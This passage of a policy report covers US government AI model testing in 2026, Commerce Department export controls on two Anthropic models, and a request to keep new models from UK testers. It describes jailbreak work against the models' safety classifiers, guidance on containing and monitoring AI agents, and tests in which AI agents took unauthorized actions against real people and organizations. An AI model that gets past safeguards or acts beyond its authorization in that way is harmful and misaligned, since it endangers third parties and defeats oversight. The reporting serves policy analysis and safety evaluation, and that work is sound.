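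After officials met with the companies on December 3, the White House said each company would form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and their board committees will aim to hold a first compliance review by the same date. These dates make it easier to notice if a company falls behind, though the accord sets no legal penalty for this.

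### How voluntary the scheme is

The June order does not legally require developers to do anything. The White House denied that it was overseeing all new models and said that doing so would chill free speech and innovation, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The CSIS researchers call the sharing of models "purely voluntary" and doubt that the order will change much, because most of the major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. Kit Conklin of the Atlantic Council considers the voluntary framework a strength because, with classified benchmarks, it lets the government understand the risks without slowing American companies in their race with China, as Conklin thinks a licensing system would.

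Several law firms were less sure that companies could comfortably stay out. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form" and emphasizes how much it sets up, including the NSA's benchmarks and a review period before release. Because the threshold is classified, a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by asking the government. Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* suggests that companies that take part may face less scrutiny from regulators and sell to the government faster. Companies that stay out would then be at a disadvantage, especially if they want federal contracts.

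Free-market analysts had mixed views of the order. Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute credited the administration with rejecting licensing but disliked the government's growing role in identifying covered models and selecting partners (Crews and Melugin, *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*). Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but called the NSA director's discretion a "dangerous precedent".

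Other critics worried that the scheme was too voluntary. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House adviser on science policy, pointed out that it depends on the goodwill of companies, and that a developer could easily rush a model to market instead of waiting for a federal review. Ferren expects the leading American developers to take part anyway, if only to avoid stricter rules, but warns that other developers' models may soon match the hacking abilities of theirs.

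The Mythos episode is the best evidence on whether a company can refuse. The White House had no framework or order in April, but its objection still held up Anthropic's expansion, according to Kahn. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk, so it had more to lose than most companies from another quarrel with the government. The scheme is legally voluntary, but a large American developer in that position has less choice than the word suggests. A small open-source developer with no federal business is freer to refuse, and a foreign company is entirely free to do so. Their models may become just as good at hacking, and the government has much less influence over whether they submit them.

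## The US testing center in 2026: new agreements and a halt to public reports

Four weeks before Trump signed the June order, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. The White House soon told CAISI to take down the announcement, and in June told it to stop publishing assessments of models. CAISI kept testing, though it lost two directors in about three months and had roughly an eighth of UK AISI's budget. By November, White House officials had asked some of CAISI's staff to report to them.

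### The agreements of May 2026

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, released on May 5, describes arrangements much like those of 2024. One stated aim is to keep the government informed about international competition in AI.

CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson described both partnerships as "ongoing" under updated memoranda of understanding. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that all five major American laboratories were taking part, but did not count Meta among the five.

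As in 2024, NIST announced the agreements without publishing their texts, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the renegotiation changed. In 2024, NIST said that US AISI planned to work with UK AISI on suggesting safety improvements to Anthropic and OpenAI, but in 2026 it named no foreign partner. Companies were still working with UK AISI, however. Microsoft announced an agreement with it on the same day as its American one, and Google DeepMind had expanded its research partnership with the institute in December 2025.

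By 2026, developers frequently supplied models with reduced safeguards for the tests themselves. In the 2024 test of Claude, such models were used only to grade answers.

The new agreements allow testing in classified settings, where specialists can ask a model questions whose correct answers are secret and compare its advice with what the government knows about real weapons or attacks. But the center cannot freely share the results with the public, or with a foreign institute whose staff lack the necessary clearance.

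Much of the specialist knowledge comes through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The taskforce helps because CAISI is too small to employ its own experts on every kind of weapon. Through it, the security agencies had a regular part in CAISI's work before the June order put the NSA in charge of measuring hacking ability.

Microsoft published a fuller account of its agreements, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Microsoft and NIST are to develop better adversarial assessments, which probe a model for unexpected behavior, ways to misuse it and ways it can fail. They plan shared datasets and procedures to make the tests easier to repeat. The British agreement covers dangerous abilities and safeguards. It also covers how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations, which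 CAISI does not list among its priorities.

The mention of unexpected behavior is significant, because Lutnick's 2025 list of priorities had left out harm without an attacker.

### More than 40 evaluations, about five public reports

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, but the public could read only roughly five of them: the two joint reports of 2024 and a few assessments of Chinese models. The proportion is rough because NIST did not explain what it counts as one evaluation, but most of the center's testing had clearly never been public. In early June, the center's news list on NIST's website included no report devoted to an American model after the o1 test of December 2024.

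Some of this secrecy is easy to justify. Companies show the center unannounced models that they may never sell, and a detailed report could reveal a trade secret or a working method of attack. These reasons are weaker once a model is on the market, as the detailed joint reports of 2024 show.

When the June halt began, the public had already gone 18 months without a government report on a new American model, so the halt took away less than it first appears to.

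### The instructions from the White House

The May announcement disappeared from the center's website within weeks. White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they completed the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Commerce Department gave no reason. The removal concealed little, because NIST had already emailed the news to its subscribers, and it did not end the agreements. In July, two sources told Transformer, for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, that the center was testing frontier models as it always had.

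Shortly after Trump signed the June order, several officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, gave the instruction to stop publishing assessments while the government implemented the order. According to the Journal's sources, some officials saw the instruction as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control over model evaluation. The order was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pushed to give security more weight in these evaluations. A national security memorandum from the same week named security officials, but not CAISI, in its section on AI threats.

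Other officials resented Cairncross' growing influence. They thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman responded that the whole administration was "working closely together" and praised Cairncross.

OpenAI called for CAISI to have more money and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the center was capable of sophisticated testing. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer CAISI, which it already worked with and which had no power to delay a release. AI analysts told the Journal that developers might worry about national security officials judging a model risky and slowing its release.

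### What the center still published

The halt was not complete, and on July 17 the center published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

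The evaluators found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attack programs, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. GLM-5.2 appeared harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, but this resistance is of limited value because anyone running the model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

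The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed six days later. It is unclear whether the White House made an exception for Chinese models or had never meant the halt to cover them. Both reports suited the administration because they showed American models in the lead and revealed little about any individual model. In the Kimi K3 findings, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the two best closed models, which they did not name, had completed the simulated network attack in six and seven out of ten attempts, respectively.

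The halt was supposed to last while agencies implemented the June order. They finished the early-access framework by August 1, but in early December the newest model assessment in NIST's news list was still the one of Kimi K3. The May agreements were also still missing from the list.

The Associated Press reported that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Five Democratic senators also wrote to senior officials on August 3 about the government's limits on access to advanced models. They asked for an unclassified account of the policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The senators argued that unpredictable, secret decisions could push customers toward Chinese models. The same argument applies to secret test results, since a foreign customer has little reason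 to trust a government's approval of a model without seeing the evidence.

The center has stopped publishing reports on individual models, but it still publishes guidance. In October it helped write detailed advice on controlling AI agents, and it has since issued draft guidance on measuring uplift. The Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research.

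### Changes of director and a small budget

CAISI lacked stable leadership during its disputes with the White House. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it. Burns had moved across the country and given up equity in Anthropic to take the job, but was out after four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House had realized Burns used to work for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

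Giving up equity removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it does not remove all loyalty to former colleagues. A ban on hiring from the main laboratories would also make it harder for a testing center to find staff with relevant experience, because few others have worked closely with unreleased frontier models.

Chris Fall took over the same month. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had most recently advised the deputy commerce secretary. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed Fall's resignation on July 20. In Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), a department official describes the appointment as interim from the outset. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and was already assessing candidates for the permanent post. Raman was still acting head in November.

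Congress allocates CAISI $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget according to the Associated Press. Transformer gives a smaller ratio, almost six to one, mainly because it includes a $10 million loan to CAISI from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for updating government technology. CAISI is spending the loan over two years, which brings its funding for 2026 to about $15 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

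Transformer reports that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for its Mythos and Fable models credit UK AISI with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found some that were classified or that the companies left out, but it has not recently published any reports on American models that would show what it contributed.

### The new name and the Super Intelligence Force

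The center became CAISSI because of executive order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which Trump signed on September 29. By the following afternoon, NIST had retitled its general page about AI, which it has kept since 2017, *Super intelligence*. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term to Congress, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. The center's duties stayed the same as in June 2025, except that their description now uses "SI" in place of "AI".

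The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, could matter more to the center than the name does. It is a task force that coordinates federal AI policy and the government's dealings with companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. As CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports, it answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has four leaders:

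| Leader | Government post | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton (head) | Director of National Intelligence | Chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission; US attorney in New York |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Solicitor general of Virginia |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of war for research and engineering | Chief business officer of Uber |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Managing partner of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz |

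Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent will also belong to the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the testing center, and Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists no AI research jobs among their earlier posts.

The Force has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. Counting from the announcement, its report would be due around the start of February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the Force will study how the government learns about AI-related breaches and hacks, and how it could use its existing powers to respond better. The Force could find the center's staff useful for this because they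 test for such dangers, but the administration has not publicly explained how the two will work together.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael showed the administration treating model safety as a national security matter, with the discretion and secrecy that go with it. Toh feared that this would overshadow risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's presence partly addresses the concern about consumers, since the Federal Trade Commission is the main federal consumer protection agency, but it does not make test results public.

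### Independence or influence

On October 12, the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to CNA's summary, the three, whose names are not public, would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. A senior Commerce official described a more cooperative start, saying Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center.

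In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI formally remains part of the Commerce Department, so it isn't clear who would decide if Raman and the White House disagreed about a test.

Critics of the arrangement fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such judgments. A testing center is useful partly because it can deliver unwelcome findings, for instance that a politically favored company's model gives dangerous help with biology. Staff who report to the president's advisers may find that harder, especially after what happened to Burns.

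Supporters argue that closeness to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Their case is good on influence. According to Transformer, CAISI played only a peripheral part in the June decision to restrict two Anthropic models, although it appears to have tested one of them days earlier. No one in the government had to listen to its evaluators. If the president's advisers make the decisions, evaluators who work beside them have a better chance of being heard.

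The argument about funding is weaker. Congress sets the center's regular budget, so the White House can request more money but cannot grant it. The allocation was still $10 million in November.

The center already had little independence under the Commerce Department. While it answered to Lutnick, the White House removed a director, took down an announcement and stopped the reports. Britain also moved its institute closer to the head of government in 2026, when it transferred UK AISI to the Cabinet Office. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Yet the institute has continued to publish unflattering findings about American models, including a September report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

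Working near a country's leader therefore doesn't have to stop a testing institute from publishing. The halt to publication threatens CAISI's credibility more than its new reporting line does. If the center published its results, outsiders could look for signs of political pressure, such as a missing test or a conclusion that the scores don't support. Without published results, the public has to trust both the evaluators and the officials above them.

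The White House accord has raised a separate doubt about the center's purpose. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies set up internal evaluation teams and hire outside evaluators. The center could answer more easily if it published its findings.

### What foreign institutes can still get

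CAISSI can still offer other institutes its methods. On October 16, it joined the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in publishing ten voluntary practices for controlling AI agents during training and testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices draw on CAISSI's experience running secure tests of frontier models.

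The practices cover agents that break their operator's rules or controls by taking significant actions no one told them to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they don't cover an agent hijacked by an attacker, because that agent is following someone's instructions. Part of the work with Microsoft also addresses harm that occurs without an attacker.

The advice is that operators should give agents access only to what a task requires, run them in disposable computing environments, and route network traffic through a monitored gateway. Operators should also plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent strays outside its limits. After an incident, they should check that the monitoring and shutdown controls work before restarting the agent. UK AISI had good reason to want such advice, since its own agents had acted against real people and organizations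 in July. UK AISI and other institutes can use the document without access to any American model.

The agencies also ask developers to voluntarily report incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. If companies do so, CAISSI will learn about failures that foreign testers might otherwise discover on their own. It could warn its partners, but the request does not commit it to do so.

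The US center can also cooperate privately with other institutes, since the halt concerned public reports. The 2024 memorandum between Britain and the United States still provides for sharing research and information where company contracts and secrecy rules allow. An institute in Kenya or Canada that had relied on published reports would need its own arrangement.

Published results let institutes check their scores against each other's, and private sharing is a poor substitute for this. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. The same month, UK AISI separately estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking. Any institute could see that the two findings agreed and compare its own tests of GLM-5.2 with them. CAISI has published nothing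 that would allow such a comparison for the American models it tests before release.

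## The export-control order against two Anthropic models

The order Trump signed in June expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before letting any foreign national use its two newest models. Anthropic had launched them three days earlier, after American and British evaluators had tested them. It responded to the requirement by switching both models off for all its customers. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

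### The launch and the tests before it

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for the general public, has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry. They also check for attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

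Mythos 5 lacks the hacking safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, the program through which it had shared Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published a week before the launch, invited about 150 more organizations to join. They came from more than 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), so foreign access to Anthropic's best hacking model was about to grow considerably.

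In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff tried to break the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that this testing took thousands of hours in total. UK AISI also tested the model's hacking ability and its alignment, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

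None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user use the model as if it had no safeguards. But Anthropic disclosed at launch that UK AISI had "made progress towards one" in a brief initial test. When the company defended its safeguards three days later, it repeated that nobody had found a universal jailbreak but did not mention UK AISI's progress.

An unnamed person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved Fable 5's release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). This person is the only source for the claim, and any such approval would have had no legal force.

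### The directive of June 12

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

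How the finding reached senior officials is less certain. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* cites anonymous sources who said that Amazon and the government discussed it before the order. One of them said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took part. Several officials, including Lutnick and National Cyber Director Cairncross, then had tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official, whom Politico did not name, calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

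Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It required the company, until further notice, to have an "individually-validated license" to export either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

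The directive did not bar Americans from using either model. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone's access to both models that evening. Its older models stayed available.

### The dispute over Fable 5's safeguards

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk of diversion, meaning that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get to use the models. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said publicly that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or take the model down. Officials also reportedly feared that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*,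 warns that this report has a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique had found only minor flaws. It later reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could find the same ones. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If a Chinese model can do the same work, withholding Fable 5 does little to keep that particular ability from Chinese intelligence.

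Anthropic said its classifiers have a deliberate safety margin. They block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones slip through, and a weak jailbreak may unlock only the harmless ones. Anthropic believed Amazon's researchers had unlocked only requests within this margin. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross, arguing that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders without a real risk to justify it.

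Anthropic has the better evidence on the narrow question of what Amazon's technique exposed, although it comes from Anthropic's own tests. The officials' worry was still not unreasonable, because a method that gets past a classifier once may lead to a stronger method, and UK AISI's progress toward a universal jailbreak suggested that the safeguards had limits.

Hoefer distinguishes two standards a government could use. The first, which underlies Anthropic's defense, restricts a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. The second is stricter and restricts any model with a sensitive ability, because an ability can't be taken back once it has spread. That standard is defensible, but it would cover nearly every frontier model. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch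 for Frontier AI*), so it was not applying the stricter standard consistently either.

This inconsistency made it easier to suspect a grudge. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. But Hegseth's reaction is not evidence of Lutnick's motive, and Sacks said the administration wanted the matter settled quickly.

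The government has not published the assessment behind the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). Yet Transformer had found that CAISI played only a peripheral part in the decision, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has described their view fairly, the department restricted Fable 5 over safeguards that its own testers rated highly. CAISI could resolve this by publishing its results, but the White House told it in July to stop doing so.

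### How one letter can require a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security usually controls exports through published rules and a list of sensitive items. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which says that a particular export now needs a license and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein notes that the bureau had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but Kessler testified that an "is informed" letter does not need their approval and that the letter in this case had no interagency review.

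Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second, under a regulation on military intelligence, lets the bureau require a license when an item might reach intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

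That regulation fits the stated concern about foreign intelligence services but not the scope of the order, which applied to Canadians and Britons as much as to Russians. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking capabilities supports the concern, but it knows of no precedent for using the regulation to require a license for every foreign person in the world.

The order covered foreigners living in the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The reasoning is that people take what they learn with them. Releasing technology to a German engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco therefore counts as exporting it to Germany, while an immigrant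 with a green card does not count as a foreign person. Rozenshtein points out that such a rule could keep Anthropic's foreign researchers from accessing the model they were supposed to repair.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Export rules assume that something moves from one party to another. Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send text to a server and get text back, while the weights stay where they are. Rozenshtein considers three things that the government might have been controlling:

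- **The weights.** These fit the rules best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But a control on weights would affect only some of Anthropic's staff, not its customers.
- **The answers.** The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's order was aimed at the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make.
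- **Access to the running model.** This matches what the directive actually did, and it has the weakest legal support.

In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. In 2016 it added that technology does not count as released just because someone could access it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought the bureau did not yet have the power to regulate it.

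The government's best counterargument is distillation. A foreign laboratory that sends a model enough questions can train its own model on the answers, gradually gaining some of the ability that the weights contain. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds that a skilled programmer can also laboriously reconstruct ordinary software's source code from a finished program, but the rule on deemed exports still doesn't cover finished programs.

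The comparison is persuasive for an occasional user but less so for an organized campaign of millions of questions. Such a campaign would justify blocking suspected distillers, as Fable 5's classifiers were already meant to do, but not every foreigner.

Two challenges soon followed. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a dozen questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets for emerging technologies, and what would persuade it to lift the controls. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued the government, alleging that it had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later, but in July Kessler still described them as a tool it could use again.

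### The list of June 26

In a letter of June 26, Lutnick allowed some of Mythos 5's previous users to regain access. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide the model to organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, gave a similar count. In a post included in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026), Anthropic described the organizations as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

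Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5, even though only Fable 5 had hacking safeguards. This sequence is understandable because Anthropic knew exactly who would be using Mythos 5, while anyone with an account could use Fable 5.

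The list also had the odd effect that a French programmer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5, but the French government could not. Lutnick called the listed organizations "trusted partners", a term from the June order, but in this case the commerce secretary made the final decision on which organizations qualified, and that decision was backed by criminal penalties.

### How foreign access came back

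Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on June 30. His letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, removed the license requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). 9to5Mac reports that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity.

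Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted ordinary programming work more often. The company promised "designated government partners" earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. It presented these promises as part of partnership with the US government and did not name any foreign institute.

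| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | General public, worldwide | Glasswing partners |
| June 12–26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26–30 | No customers | Listed US organizations, including their foreign staff |
| From July 1 | General public, worldwide | Listed US organizations; Anthropic was discussing wider access with the government |

Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreign users. Anthropic no longer needed a license to share it abroad, but it was still coordinating with the government about Glasswing's other members, both American and foreign. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union had won an offer of access to Mythos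 in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it days later. On July 1, a European Commission spokesman was still looking forward to more talks about access.

Neither Lutnick's published words nor Anthropic's statements on the controls mention access for foreign government testers. The directive still covered these testers because the regulations count organizations not incorporated in the United States as foreign persons, and the June 26 list contained only American organizations. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports, citing an unnamed source, that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

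UK AISI regained access to Mythos 5. AI agents acted against real people and organizations during the July hacking tests, and 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions involved that model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute had the model with Anthropic's hacking safeguards turned off. But no published term of the June settlement entitled the institute to that access, and Anthropic later launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, without a British test beforehand.

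### What a test before release was worth

Anthropic had given both governments' evaluators the chance to test Fable 5, and the Commerce Department still forced it off the market within three days. The testing agreements could not prevent this because they cover access and research and do not commit the government to accept the results. Hoefer observes that CAISI can measure what a model does, but no published standard connects its findings to a restriction. A developer therefore can't know in advance which result would keep its model on sale.

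Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path in the June order. This makes sense as a warning to companies that refuse testing, but Anthropic had submitted its model for testing before the launch, so its experience gives other developers less reason to expect that cooperation will protect them. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model when outside tests reveal unacceptable risks. Anthropic's objection was that no statute set out a clear and fair process.

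UK AISI had even less protection than Anthropic. Its access depended on the company's consent, and a letter to the company ended that access the same evening. There was no finding against the institute, and it had no role in the talks that followed. A policy paper from the University of Surrey recommends that countries negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would have to bind the Commerce Department, and neither Britain's 2024 memorandum with the United States nor its 2025 technology deal does so.

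## The request to keep new models from the UK institute

The June directive had the force of law, but in September the White House tried to limit British access with a request. Politico reported on September 24, 2026, that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Less than three weeks later, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would have early access. Nobody has published the request or the terms on which it ended, so the public knows about both mainly through anonymous officials and British ministers.

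### What ONCD asked for

CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. A British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard, so it is fairly certain that the request was made. Its date is not public, which matters because Anthropic had released one of the withheld models, Claude Mythos 5.1, more than three weeks before Politico's story.

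The senior official said the White House wanted to review new models and make sure US systems were secure before American partners received the models. This makes sense for a model that is good at hacking, since agencies can use it to find and repair flaws in their own networks before anyone else has it. The official also gave a blunter reason, which Mint quotes: "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

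It is hard to check whether this was an established policy. Trump's June order put US agencies first but did not mention foreign institutes. British and American evaluators had both tested Fable 5 before its launch that month, and which group started first is not public. A rule that the Americans go first would still allow a British test before release if the US review ended early enough.

### A request and an order

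In his June letter to Anthropic, Lutnick cited specific legal powers and threatened penalties. The press accounts of ONCD's request mention no legal power or penalty, so either company could apparently have refused without breaking the law.

A private request is also harder to contest than a directive. The June directive led to a lawsuit and questions from Congress. A request gives a court much less to review, and the White House does not have to justify it in writing or announce when it ends.

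ONCD had used the same method in June, when it and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came about two weeks after the directive to Anthropic. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* describes a briefing at which OpenAI's executives pointed out that the voluntary process promised in Trump's order did not exist yet.

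CNBC later reported a similar disagreement over how much choice the companies had. Its two sources said the administration was dictating who could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI, while the White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

Anthropic's June dispute with some of the same officials gave it particular reason to take ONCD's wishes seriously, even without a threat. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened new export controls in September.

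### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

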